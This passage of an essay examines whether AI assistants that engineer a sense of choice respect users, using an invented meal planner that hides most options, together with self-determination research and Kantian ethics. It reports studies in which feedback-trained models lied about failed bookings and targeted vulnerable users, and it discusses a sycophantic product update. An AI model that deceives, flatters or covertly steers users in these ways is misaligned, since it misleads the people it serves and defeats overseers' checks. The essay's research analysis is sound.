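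The evidence for this is suggestive but fragile. With 22 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison. Both became significant when the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or how far they had got, but not when they adjusted for how much money was left. Adjusting for the use of help is also questionable, because the button and the timer may have affected how often people used it.

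In written comments, people with the button said they liked deciding how many moves the system made, and people with the timer said they liked deciding when it would step in. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that giving up control over exactly when the help came didn't reduce the sense of agency. That's plausible, since setting a timer is also a decision, but a lack of complaints in a few comments is weak evidence. Liking the help was also a poor guide to its value, since the timer group finished with less money than the group that had no help and made no more progress.

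### What SDT asks of designers

*Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2020), by Rafael Calvo, Dorian Peters, Karina Vold and SDT co-founder Richard Ryan, brings SDT more directly into AI design. It proposes that designers consider six areas of a person's experience with a technology: the decision to adopt it, the interface, the task it helps with, the behaviour that the task belongs to, the person's life as a whole, and society. The paper applies this to a system that recommends videos.

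They separate these areas because a technology can support autonomy in one while undermining it in another. For example, a viewer might find it easy to skip, save and search for videos, and willingly choose every one she watches, but wish at the end of the month that she had spent the time differently. Surveys about the interface or the videos would miss this. The list also includes society, so a system could fail because of its effects on people who never use it and whom nobody would think to survey.

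Calvo and colleagues' framework also includes a requirement that is unrelated to ratings. They argue that people tend to see algorithms as impartial extensions of themselves, though an algorithm may represent a third party's interests, and that this affects the user's autonomy. On this view, a shopping assistant secretly designed to serve a bookseller's interests has a problem even if every customer is delighted with it.

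The framework by Peters, Calvo and Ryan includes the question of whose interests a system serves, but no measure of how far users' decisions follow those interests. The questionnaires they had already developed for several of its areas rely on self-report, so they share the limits of other SDT scales. A persuasive chatbot could score well on all of them. People might find it easy to use and be glad of its help, and choosing one book would hardly affect their satisfaction with life. Salvi and colleagues did measure the effect on decisions in the bookshop experiment, by giving otherwise identical chatbots different instructions and counting how many more people chose the sponsored books.

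## A worked example: an assistant designed to produce a sense of choice

None of the chatbot experiments measured felt autonomy, steering and later wellbeing in the same people. An invented example can show what SDT's findings would imply about an assistant whose users feel autonomous while its developer decides the outcome.

The developer of a meal-planning assistant wants its users to eat less salt. The assistant has 20 weekly plans. Three contain 5 grams of salt a day, 14 contain 7.5 grams and three contain 10 grams. It shows each user only the three low-salt plans, which feature beans, fish and chicken, and asks "Which suits you best?" It never mentions salt or the other 17 plans. When it then asks users to rate how far the choice felt like their own, their ratings average about 6 out of 7.

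### What the user controls

A user who prefers the fish gets the fish, and would have got the beans if she had preferred them, so she has full control over which of the three plans she follows. But the assistant would have offered her the same three plans if she had wanted more salt. Unless she adds salt herself or deletes the app, the developer decides how much salt she eats.

To measure the steering, suppose there are 100 users and each plan is the favourite of five of them. The developer could show them every plan, only the low-salt plans or, if it sold salty ready meals, only the three saltiest plans.

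| Plans shown | Users on a low-salt plan | Average salt per day | Users who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 15 | 7.5 g | 100 |
| Three lowest in salt | 100 | 5 g | 15 |
| Three highest in salt | 0 | 10 g | 15 |

Changing only the developer's aim can therefore shift everyone's intake by 5 grams a day. Users of the salty version get the same question about the same number of plans, so they would probably also give ratings of about 6.

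Most users would have little to complain about in either version. If a user's tastes have nothing to do with salt, the best of her three plans will rank about fifth on average on her full list of 20. Only about one user in ten will be offered no plan from the top half of her list.

Flynn, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Dish swap across a weekly menu can deliver health and sustainability gains*. They rearranged the dinners at a University of Bristol residence that offered three dishes a night. They kept the week's 15 dishes but put popular dishes with a high carbon footprint on the same evenings, so that these competed with each other. The carbon footprint of students' meals fell by 30.7% without the students noticing. In a simulation, another arrangement cut salt by 14.1%. Average satisfaction fell from 3.19 to 3.12 out of 4 on one menu and from 3.34 to 3.04 on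 the other. The second drop isn't trivial, though the researchers had no individual data to test it. The students could still eat every dish at some point in the week, whereas the assistant's users never see 17 of the plans.

People do give lower ratings when they dislike the result. In *Effect of a portion-size default nudge on meat consumption and diner satisfaction*, an experiment in Stanford University dining halls, smaller default portions lowered satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation and left diners hungrier. If the low-salt meals were bland, users might rate the assistant lower too, but because of the taste, not the hidden plans.

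### Three readings of the evidence

SDT researchers have repeatedly found that people who feel more autonomous tend to do better. Whether the assistant's user would also benefit from feeling autonomous depends on why. Felt autonomy might only predict wellbeing, or it might cause wellbeing. It might also be a sign that people really endorse what they are doing, and the endorsement produces the benefit.

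| Reading | Now | After a year | When she learns of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | She is probably doing better than someone who rates her choice 3 | The same, if the rating still means what it meant in the studies | No prediction until she gives a new rating |
| Cause | Raising her rating has done her some good | The benefit lasts as long as the feeling | The benefit shrinks only if the feeling does |
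| Sign | She benefits if she would endorse eating less salt | She keeps the habit if she endorses it, and otherwise drifts back | Little changes if she endorses the aim; otherwise the rating and the benefit both fall |

The predictor reading has the most evidence but is the least useful to a designer. *The validation of the Norwegian Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale* reports that, among 326 people, autonomy satisfaction correlated at .57 with vitality and .60 with satisfaction with life, which is roughly a third of the variance of each. But a rating of one meal plan would surely predict much less than these ratings of life in general do. The correlation also gives the developer no reason to think that raising a rating from 5 to 6 would make anyone better off.

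On the cause reading, it would, but the evidence for this is weaker than the correlations suggest, because the three needs tend to be met together. When *Paths to Autonomous Motivation and Well-being* analysed all three at once among students in the health professions, competence and relatedness had significant direct links to wellbeing, but autonomy did not. Its estimated link (0.26) was nearly as large as those of competence (0.29) and relatedness (0.32), but much less precise, so the study doesn't rule out a real effect. Experiments on small choices do show that choosing can raise motivation, but mostly within a single session. The cause reading also implies, awkwardly, that the developer has a reason to keep the other 17 plans secret if the feeling of choice produces the benefit and the truth would spoil that feeling.

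The sign reading fits best with what Ryan and Deci mean by autonomy. Suppose that 60 of the 100 users would say, if asked, that they want to eat less salt, and 40 would not. All 100 may give a 6, because the assistant asked them about beans, fish and chicken. The rating happens to accompany an aim that the 60 share with the developer, but it doesn't show whether the other 40 endorse eating less salt, which is the one thing the developer cares about.

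Eating less salt may also lower a user's blood pressure regardless of how she feels about it, so a drop would not show that her sense of choice had helped her.

Two studies suggest that many people would react calmly if they found out. Arrazat, Cambriels and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of increasing the availability of vegetarian options on main meal choices*, doubled the share of vegetarian meals at a French university cafeteria without telling students. The share of students choosing them rose from 23% to 45%, and satisfaction didn't fall. Only 5.5% of the 506 students who answered a later questionnaire had noticed the change. Once they knew, half recalled eating more vegetarian meals than usual, and 19% of that half considered this a burden, though the question didn't cover how they felt about the secrecy.

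Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, showed Facebook users which posts an algorithm had been leaving out of their feeds. Many had assumed that their friends were excluding them. At a follow-up two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with the site as before, and they felt more in control of it. Knowing about the algorithm had led them to use Facebook more actively. A user who learns about the 17 missing plans could use the assistant more actively too, but only if it let her see those plans.

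The assistant clearly fits the evidence on the predictor reading, but that reading gives nobody a reason to build it. On the cause reading, it might do some good while the feeling lasts, but its later effects would need checking, since the retirement-home residents declined after their visits ended. On the sign reading, it helps at most the 60 users who share its aim, and they could have got the same plans by asking for them.

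### When the rating becomes the target

In the studies behind all three readings, nobody had usually been adjusting conditions to raise people's reports of autonomy. When a student in an ordinary survey reports feeling autonomous, for example, the lessons usually haven't been adjusted to produce that answer. A developer who trains an assistant on felt autonomy would be adjusting the assistant's behavior to raise users' reports of it.

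The general problem is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose a rating is *R* = *E* + *D*, where *E* is how far the user endorses the choice and *D* is everything else that raises the rating, such as a charming manner or not knowing about the alternatives. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises mathematical results on what happens to a goal like *E* when a system selects for ever higher values of *R*. If extreme values are more common in *E* than in *D*, selecting for high ratings still raises *E*. As extreme values of *D* become more common, selection stops raising *E* and can eventually reduce it.

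These results don't transfer exactly to a scale that stops at 7, but a similar problem arises in practice. To raise *E*, the assistant would have to find out what a user wants and sometimes offer her a plan that misses the salt target. It can raise *D* by leaving plans out and asking a friendly question. Training on *R* rewards both equally, and raising *D* is easier.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down if told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the model began claiming that bookings had succeeded or trying to talk users out of the trip. In another task, users asked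 for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and treated the rest normally, so a check on typical conversations could easily miss the problem.

Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in a real product, an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on. People who tried the update in small tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The update included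 several other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

Sharma and colleagues found that picking answers with a preference model barely affected disempowerment. This is less of a conflict than it looks, because Anthropic had trained that model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, not simply to predict a thumbs up.

All of this evidence concerns approval, and a system trained on felt autonomy might go wrong differently. Training would do little to encourage flattery that didn't make people feel free, but it would strongly encourage avoiding visible pressure. The investors in Yang's experiment felt more pressure from assistants that openly questioned their decision than from the one that quietly altered their letter. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for wellbeing, argues that assistants already treat supporting autonomy as simply deferring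 to users, when they could support it by challenging users and pointing out trade-offs. Training on autonomy ratings could discourage a dietary assistant from saying "You told me you wanted less salt, and this plan has 10 grams," even though a good adviser sometimes has to say this.

### A study that could decide between the readings

To separate the readings, researchers would need to find people who feel equally autonomous but differ in control, and follow them for months. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, offer a partial model. They gave 762 Americans a Twitter feed with a working popularity slider, a fake slider, or another arrangement, such as no setting. *The Illusion of Control*, the earlier experiment on feed settings, had found that a fake slider raised satisfaction by about 1 point on a 7-point scale. Hsu, Koshy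 and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.13 points. This considerably weakens the case that fake controls please people, at least during a minute of browsing.

Hsu and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that the earlier feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a slider that shuffled them gave people something new to read. A fake control in the meal-plan study would have to give people no hidden benefit.

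Suppose the assistant asks every participant how much salt she wants in her diet and shows her three plans. In the real-control group, her answer determines the salt level. In the apparent-control group, the assistant ignores her answer and uses that of a randomly chosen partner, so that both groups eat the same amount of salt on average.

| | Selection hidden | Selection disclosed |
|---|---|---|
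| **Real control** | Her answer sets the salt level, and the assistant doesn't explain how it picked the plans | The assistant explains that her answer picked three of the 20 plans |
| **Apparent control** | Her partner's answer sets the level, and the assistant doesn't explain how it picked the plans | The assistant explains that somebody else's answer picked them |

The two groups in the hidden column have the same conversation, so they should start with the same felt autonomy. If felt autonomy causes wellbeing, they should also do equally well while their ratings stay equal. If it is only a sign of endorsement, the apparent-control group should do worse even before its ratings fall, and the loss should occur among people whose partner wanted a different amount of salt. The disclosed column would show whether knowing about the selection harms users who set the level themselves.

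People may enjoy food more simply because it has the amount of salt they like, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers should ask separately what participants like and what they think they should eat. Participants who love crisps but want to cut down would be especially informative. Hsu and colleagues also suspect that "I felt in control" meant "I could have changed the feed" to some participants and "I did change it" to others, so the questionnaire should distinguish these two meanings.

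After six months, the researchers would tell everyone in the hidden groups how the assistant had picked their plans, then follow them for another six. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups takes about 400 people in each, or roughly 2,100 at the start across the four groups if a quarter drop out. A fifth group could use an assistant that the developer retrains every month on its autonomy ratings. If those ratings rose while wellbeing stayed flat, the ratings would have failed as a training target.

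### Four versions of the assistant

Even a clear result would not settle whether the developer treats users properly. In Kant's terms, that depends on whether users could share the developer's aim. Four versions of the assistant differ on this point. The figures assume that the 60 users who want less salt have the same tastes as everyone else, that nobody quits, and that 20 users ask for the full list when they can and pick a saltier favourite from it.

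| Version | What the assistant does | Users on a low-salt plan | Average salt per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | Shows three plans and doesn't mention salt | 100 | 5.0 g |
| Disclosed aim | Says it picked these three of 20 because they are low in salt | 100 | 5.0 g |
| Disclosed aim, all plans on request | Says the same, and shows the other 17 to anyone who asks | 80 | 5.6 g |
| Aim set by the user | Asks first, and shows only low-salt plans to those who want less salt | 66 | 6.0 g |

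When users set the aim, the average reduction in salt intake is 1 gram smaller, and the entire difference comes from the 40 users who did not want to eat less salt.

*Self++* (2026), a design framework that draws on SDT, requires that users be able to see how a system weighs their options and to override it, and that the system not covertly introduce new goals. The hidden-aim version meets none of these requirements. Disclosure makes the selection visible, and the full list adds a way to override it, but the goal is still the developer's. Only the last version starts from the user's own goal, and even there the developer could steer her. If the assistant sent her a week of alarming messages about blood pressure before asking how much salt she wanted, her answer might follow the developer's aim as closely as the three-plan menu did.

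## Whether engineered choice respects the user in Kant's sense

Kant's Formula of Humanity is the command to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. "Humanity" here means the capacity to choose one's own ends by reasoning. The formula allows people to use each other. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, customers use waiters to get a meal, and waiters use customers to get tips. A developer may likewise make money from its users, or improve public health through what they eat. The word "merely" is difficult to interpret, and philosophers have mostly worked out its meaning from Kant's example of the false promise to repay a loan.

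Kant says the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of behaving toward him". The lender may share the borrower's ultimate end, such as funding cancer research, but can't share the immediate end of getting the money without ever paying it back. Similarly, many users of the meal-planning assistant share the developer's ultimate aim of better health, but in the hidden-aim version the developer's immediate aim is to get every user onto a low-salt plan without their considering salt at all.

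### Refusal, knowledge and power

In *Between Consenting Adults* (1985), the Kant scholar Onora O'Neill judges whether we treat others as persons by asking whether they *could* consent to what we do. She thinks people can consent only to what they could have stopped by refusing. Actual consent isn't enough, she argues, since people may agree to a proposal without seeing the parts of it that matter morally. A warm manner isn't enough either, because a seducer can be charming, and it isn't necessary, because a brisk exchange with a salesperson can be respectful.

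Suppose a repairer lies about what is wrong with a customer's refrigerator. The customer can turn down the repair but not the lie, because she doesn't know about it, and if she did, it wouldn't deceive her. In *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, O'Neill compares the victim of a deception to a prop or a tool.

In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that a person can assent to something only if she has "knowledge of what is going on and some power over the proceedings". She imagines a lender who sees through a borrower's false promise to repay and hands over the money anyway, because she wants him to have it. The lender still hasn't accepted a false promise. If she tells him to forget the promise and take the money, she is making a gift, and if she keeps quiet, she is only pretending to accept. The borrower's plan, as he conceived it, could not work if she knew about it and could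 stop it, which is Korsgaard's test for treating someone merely as a means.

She takes the word "cannot" literally. A thief may steal something its owner was about to give him, and the owner may not mind. The thief has still used the owner, because the owner had no chance to decide.

O'Neill's and Korsgaard's tests usually agree, since someone who doesn't know what is happening can't refuse it. Korsgaard's is more useful in practice because it separates knowledge from power, and an assistant's designer can give users one without the other.

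### The four meal planners

| Version | Can the user know the aim? | How can she refuse it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | No | Only by accident, if she happens to dislike all three plans | Fails both tests |
| Disclosed aim | Yes | By adding salt or leaving | Passes both if she is free to leave |
| Disclosed aim, all plans on request | Yes | Also by asking for another plan | Passes both |
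| Aim set by the user | It is her own | By changing her answer | Passes both, unless someone has secretly worked on her answer |

In Korsgaard's terms, a user of the hidden-aim version has some power but doesn't know about the aim she might use it to refuse. She can refuse the beans, or delete the app because the fish sounds dull. But she can't refuse to let the developer choose her dinners by their salt content, because nobody has told her about it.

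Whether the assistant's silence about how the options were picked misleads the user depends on what she reasonably takes it to mean. The developer could reply that the assistant has told no lies, and that a corner shop doesn't explain how it picks its stock. But when an assistant that presents itself as the user's own meal planner asks "Which suits you best?", it suggests that somebody picked the options with her in mind. Korsgaard would go further, since she objects even to tidying up an anecdote to get the reaction one wants. That seems too severe for ordinary conversation, but here the omission concerns the one thing the developer cares about.

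In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) uses the term "rational manipulation" for a more sympathetic kind of silence, in which an adviser who has good grounds for a conclusion deliberately leaves out a true fact because she thinks it would mislead her listener. For example, an assistant might recommend less salt without mentioning a confusing news story about it. Even then, the user would know what the assistant was trying to persuade her of.

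The disclosed-aim version is like a restaurant that serves only low-salt food and says so on the door, which wrongs nobody so long as people can eat elsewhere. If a hospital makes its patients use the assistant, or an employer offers cheaper health insurance to staff who use it, those patients and staff know the aim but have much less power over it. The disclosure also has to give people a real chance to learn the aim. The default experiments showed that many people skim notices, and Korsgaard's conditions don't require the developer to make them pay attention. A plain sentence above the three plans is enough, but one in the ninth paragraph of the terms of service isn't.

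Offering the full list on request lets users reject the developer's aim while still using the assistant. In the example, 20 of the 100 do so. If the developer responded by moving the button for the list three screens down, the result would start to depend on people giving up, and users would be able to reject the aim mostly in theory.

Letting users set the aim is the safest version, but a week of alarming messages could still make it disrespectful. Korsgaard thinks it is wrong to persuade people by distracting them from the reasons they ought to consider. Telling a user what salt does to blood pressure gives her a reason, whereas sending her a frightening message the evening before she has to answer, because frightened people agree to more, exploits her fear.

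### Why neither the rating nor the good aim settles it

The disclosed-aim version might well get lower autonomy ratings than the hidden-aim one, because someone who reads that the assistant has held back 17 plans may resent it. Judged by ratings alone, the version that fails both tests could rank above one that passes. Korsgaard gives a general reason not to judge respect by how people react. If "cannot assent" meant only "would be annoyed", the test would depend on how easygoing the victim was, and robbing someone who didn't care would pass it. Similarly, a rating of 3 from an irritable user doesn't make the most respectful version disrespectful.

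The developer might point out that, unlike the borrower, it wants something good for the people it steers. Korsgaard discusses a philanthropist who goes door to door pretending to take a survey, to find people who meet his criteria for a gift of money. He is hardly evil, but she calls his method underhanded and thinks he should have asked openly.

The latest revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) discusses Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation that helps a person reach a goal of her own. Renzo argues that the manipulator still imposes an end, namely that she should reach her goal, and doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. This applies to the 60 users who want to eat less salt, because the developer didn't ask for their agreement, even though they would gladly have given it. The aim matters in other ways. A company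 that hides salty plans to protect its customers' blood pressure does less harm than one that hides low-salt plans to sell ready meals, which is a good reason to condemn the second company more strongly.

### Are the tests too strict?

The two tests condemn some innocent behaviour if applied mechanically. An unconscious jogger can't agree to CPR or refuse it. A man planning a surprise party for his wife has to lie to a sister-in-law who can't keep a secret. A third case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more awkward for Korsgaard. Young hikers lost on a mountain secretly follow an experienced hiker down because they are too embarrassed to ask for help. They give him no chance to decide whether to help them, yet they don't seem to have wronged him.

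None of these excuses applies to the hidden menu. Unlike the jogger, who can't answer a question, the user is already answering one. The sister-in-law will soon learn the truth and presumably wants the party to succeed, but the developer doesn't plan to tell anyone, and 40 of its users don't want less salt. The assistant also changes what people eat, whereas the experienced hiker takes the route he would have taken anyway.

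The users also rely on the assistant for help. Under one proposed repair to Korsgaard's test, hiding an end is wrong only if the other person has a right to choose whether to contribute to it. This makes the test less tidy, because we then need to know what rights people have. But someone who asks an adviser for help surely has a better claim to know what the advice is for than a man on a mountain does to know who is behind him.

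### Buss's objection

The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that when it is wrong to manipulate or deceive people, this "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Martin and Strudler (2012) reconstruct her main argument in *Much Ado About Truth*. People act autonomously if they make the choice they see as justified in the circumstances. Deception doesn't prevent them from making such a choice. So deception doesn't undermine autonomy, and if it is wrong, something else must explain why.

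By this standard, a user who thinks the fish is the best of the three plans chooses it autonomously. Buss's conception of autonomy is fairly close to SDT's, since both concern whether the person endorses what she is doing. If Buss is right, the high ratings are accurate, and the objection to the hidden menu must rest on something other than a loss of autonomy.

Martin and Strudler reply that false beliefs can undermine autonomy if they are bad enough. They make exceptions for reasonable gambles, such as Columbus sailing west in the hope of reaching India, and for errors that are a person's own fault, as his would have been if he had sailed on an astrologer's advice. Otherwise, the deeper the error about the facts behind a choice, the less the choice expresses the person's autonomy. On this view, the hidden menu barely affects the autonomy of a user who doesn't care about salt but seriously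 affects that of a user whose doctor has told her to eat more of it, and the developer doesn't know which user is which. The reply depends on a disputed premise, since Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, denies that ignorance or false belief compromises autonomy at all.

Their point about trust applies more directly to AI. In Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer*, Johannes patiently wins Cordelia's trust, and she then accepts what he tells her about himself. In Martin and Strudler's view, she has handed over part of her decision-making to him, and he compromises her autonomy by abusing that trust. A user who lets an assistant decide which dinners are worth considering also hands over part of a decision, though much less is at stake.

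A stronger reply accepts most of what Buss says. She is right that manipulators usually leave their targets able to choose, and they depend on that ability. The developer needs each user to compare the beans, the fish and the chicken and make up her own mind. Renzo argues that manipulation uses people merely as means in just this way, by using their capacity to act for reasons to serve somebody else's end. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, similarly argues that a nudge can be compatible with reasoning well, and that this is itself a danger because designers can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends. The Kantian complaint is about how the developer uses the user's reasoning, so it stands even if her choice counts as fully autonomous.

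It therefore matters which sort of autonomy is at issue. David Enoch distinguishes two values that people conflate under that name. Nonalienation is roughly living in line with one's deepest commitments, and sovereignty is having the final say. The 60 users who want less salt aren't alienated from their dinners, but they didn't have the final say about the salt.

Buss also argues that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romance, in which people often conceal their feelings and present their best selves. Martin and Strudler agree that seduction can be fine, but they think it requires the complicity of the person being seduced. Two people on a date both know roughly how each is trying to influence the other, while the user of a meal planner has no comparable sign that it is designed to influence her.

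### Influence that nobody can avoid

Defenders of nudging reply differently. Hansen and Jespersen explain in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that Thaler and Sunstein regard general opposition to nudging as a non-starter because the setting of a decision always influences people anyway. For example, the assistant has to put some plan at the top of the screen, and showing twenty at once would be a nuisance.

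Some influence is inevitable, but a person who directs it toward an aim of his own still has to justify doing so. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analogy, Jones can't help bumping into people on a crowded subway train, but it doesn't follow that he may deliberately bump a rival candidate for a job out of the door just as it closes.

In the meal example, we can work out how much of the influence was inevitable. Suppose the screen has room for only three plans. If the assistant drew them at random for each user, every plan would have the same chance of ending up as her choice, so about 15 of the 100 users would choose a low-salt plan, as many as with the full list. When the developer picks the three plans by salt content, all 100 do. The small screen limits users to three plans, but the shift from 15 users to 100 comes from how the developer picks them.

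### Could the developer defend it in public?

Thaler and Sunstein limit which nudges they defend by borrowing a publicity principle from the political philosopher John Rawls, under which a government may not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend to its own citizens. The principle helps distinguish some cases. The company with the ready meals would find it hard to announce that it hides low-salt food from its customers, whereas a developer with a public-health aim could probably defend its policy quite well.

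But being able to defend a policy to the public is different from telling the person it affects. Korsgaard shows this with Kant's version of the publicity test, which requires that people be able to announce their intentions in advance without defeating their purpose. Suppose a murderer hides what he is and asks at your door whether your friend is home. You could announce publicly that you always lie to murderers, and your lie would still work, because he thinks you don't know he is one. The lie passes the test, but Korsgaard thinks the Formula of Humanity still condemns it, even though she would permit it as a defence against evil. A developer could likewise publish its salt policy on its website and rely on its users hardly ever reading it, although they, unlike the murderer, have done nothing to forfeit an honest answer.

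The appliance experiment showed that some defaults still work after disclosure. The meal example similarly assumes that all 100 users stay on low-salt plans whether or not the assistant explains itself. This supports a defence of engineered choice, because Korsgaard condemns actions that depend on the other person's ignorance, and an action that would succeed even if the person knew about it doesn't seem to depend on ignorance.

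This is a good defence of the disclosed version but not of the hidden one, because Korsgaard also requires that the person get a chance to choose the end, and a user who doesn't know about the salt target never gets that chance. The developer also had no need to hide the aim if it expected everyone to stay, and if it feared that some would leave, it was relying on their ignorance.

Mahon (2024) argues in *Why deception is worse than coercion* that deception is morally worse than coercion, other things being equal. The comparison applies here too, although neither version quite coerces anyone. A developer that openly refuses to show people salty plans treats them better than one that hides the refusal, even though both groups eat the same dinners.

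### Which nudges manipulate

T. M. Wilkinson, who teaches politics at the University of Auckland and wrote an influential 2013 article on nudging and manipulation, thinks nudges can't all be judged together. In a short statement of his position for the London School of Economics, he says the verdict on a nudge depends on both its method and the intention behind it. The same technique can work differently on different people. For example, his water bill showed how much an average family uses. Some customers might use less just to fit in, but he concluded that he had a leak and went looking for it.

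As for intention, an official who sets up an opt-out pension and is happy for people with good reasons to opt out isn't trying to control anyone. An official who plans to pass a law if the nudge fails clearly is trying to control people, and the nudge is manipulative if its method is also manipulative. By this standard, the developer's reaction to the 20 users who asked for saltier plans shows its intention. It was offering advice if it accepts their decision, but seeking control if it treats them as a fault to fix in the next update.

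Wilkinson also thinks that a little manipulation can be justified if it does enough good. He accepts, for example, painted lines that make drivers feel they are going faster than they are, because the lines may prevent crashes. This view is more plausible than Kant's absolute ban, and eating less salt might greatly benefit a population. But benefits can justify manipulation only if it is needed to achieve them. In the example, the disclosed version reduces salt by the same amount, so the reduction doesn't justify hiding the manipulation. If disclosure drove people away, the developer would face a trade-off, and the case for secrecy would be stronger than Korsgaard allows.

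### A user who asks for fewer options

Some people don't want to see 20 plans. A user might tell the assistant, "Show me three, keep them low in salt, and don't tell me what I'm missing." She gets the same screen as a user of the hidden-aim version and knows just as little about the other 17 plans. But she knows the rule that hides them, because she made it, and she can cancel it. She passes both tests, although her felt autonomy may be no higher than anyone else's.

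Wilkinson makes an exception for cases like this. He worked for eight years before joining a pension scheme, and he says he would have welcomed automatic enrolment. Aylsworth's *Autonomy and Manipulation* defends a broader exception for advertising, under which manipulating people's desires is justifiable if they accept it or would accept it. Counting hypothetical acceptance is risky. The 60 users who want less salt would probably accept the hidden menu if someone described it to them, so the exception would excuse the developer even if it never asked them.

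The limits of a general request are harder to determine. People who join a drug trial can agree that they may receive a placebo without knowing whether they have, so consent to a rule can cover particular facts that the person doesn't know. But they need to know what kind of thing others will keep from them. The user's request covers leaving out a salty noodle dish next Tuesday, but not leaving out a low-salt dish because a supermarket has paid to promote its own brand, or lowering the target to 3 grams. A box she ticked on installation, agreeing to "personalised recommendations", covers even less. It records actual consent, but to a description that leaves out the aim, which is the weakness O'Neill saw in actual consent.

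The hardest case is when she changes her mind. One evening she asks whether there is anything saltier. The assistant could lie and say no, because she wanted protection from exactly this question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Many people would think he was justified on balance but would still prefer that he had found an honest way to do it. The assistant has an easy honest option, which is to remind her of what she asked for and offer to show her the list. If she wanted to make it harder to give in, she could have asked in advance for a day's delay, or even for a lie, as a smoker might ask a friend to deny having any cigarettes. But a lie she requested in January may have become an ordinary deception by June if she has forgotten the request, so she would need a way out that she can't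 easily forget.

### Who fails to show respect?

If the assistant isn't a moral agent, it has no duties and can't disrespect anyone, but the people behind it still can. A man who has his secretary mail a false promise still makes that promise himself. In the worked example, people at the developer chose the salt target, the three plans and the silence, so the disrespect is theirs.

Often the company deploying the assistant sets its aim, rather than the developer. A health insurer might license the assistant and instruct it to promote low-salt plans without telling customers. The insurer is then the one using its customers. The developer shares the blame if it sold a system that will hide any aim a client gives it, particularly if it could easily have built in a disclosure that clients can't switch off.

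In a harder case, nobody chose the hidden menu. The developer trained the assistant to cut salt and raise autonomy ratings, and it began leaving plans out because that worked. Philosophers disagree about whether a system can manipulate people if no one intended it to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that manipulation requires no intention, while others hold that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk defines manipulation by a lack of concern for whether an influence gives people good reasons, and a system can display that lack of concern without intending anything. Marcia Baron, writing about human manipulators, thinks it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one brings it about. A company that rewards a system for changing people's diets, and never checks how it does so, fits that description.

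Responsibility can also grow over time. In the first week, the developer may not know about the missing plans. But once an engineer has seen in the logs that users never see 17 of them, and the company leaves the system running because the figures look good, the company is choosing to hide those plans.

The law has the same problem. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) warns that it may be difficult or even impossible to prove that an AI system has criminal intent. It should be easier to establish what a company told its system to do and what it rewarded in training, because the company usually has records of both.

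*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that designers treat conversational agents as fiduciaries, advisers with a duty of loyalty like the one lawyers owe their clients. The paper considers the objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty, and replies that these systems simulate an adviser's role rather than merely serving as tools. That explains well why people rely on them, but it doesn't make the system capable of owing a duty. It is simpler to say that the company owes it. Loyalty to users' interests wouldn't rule out the hidden menu either, since eating less salt may well be in their interests. To rule it out, the proposal needs its further condition that a fiduciary gives guidance but leaves the decision to the user.

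*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, divides this work between the technology and the people who run it. Under the framework, organisations should assess whether users find the system coercive or misleading, and collect their complaints about manipulation. Neither step would detect the hidden menu, because its users don't know there is anything to complain about. Another measure would end the secrecy by requiring organisations to tell users when the system's outputs are meant to influence their decisions.

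An assistant can restrict people's choices without anyone using those people in Kant's sense. Suppose a developer tests its assistant carefully and tells users what it is for, but later finds that an update has made it hide plans in a way that no reasonable test would have caught. The developer tells the people affected and fixes the fault that week. Nobody was using them, though they spent some days with a menu they had no chance to refuse and may be owed an apology or a refund.
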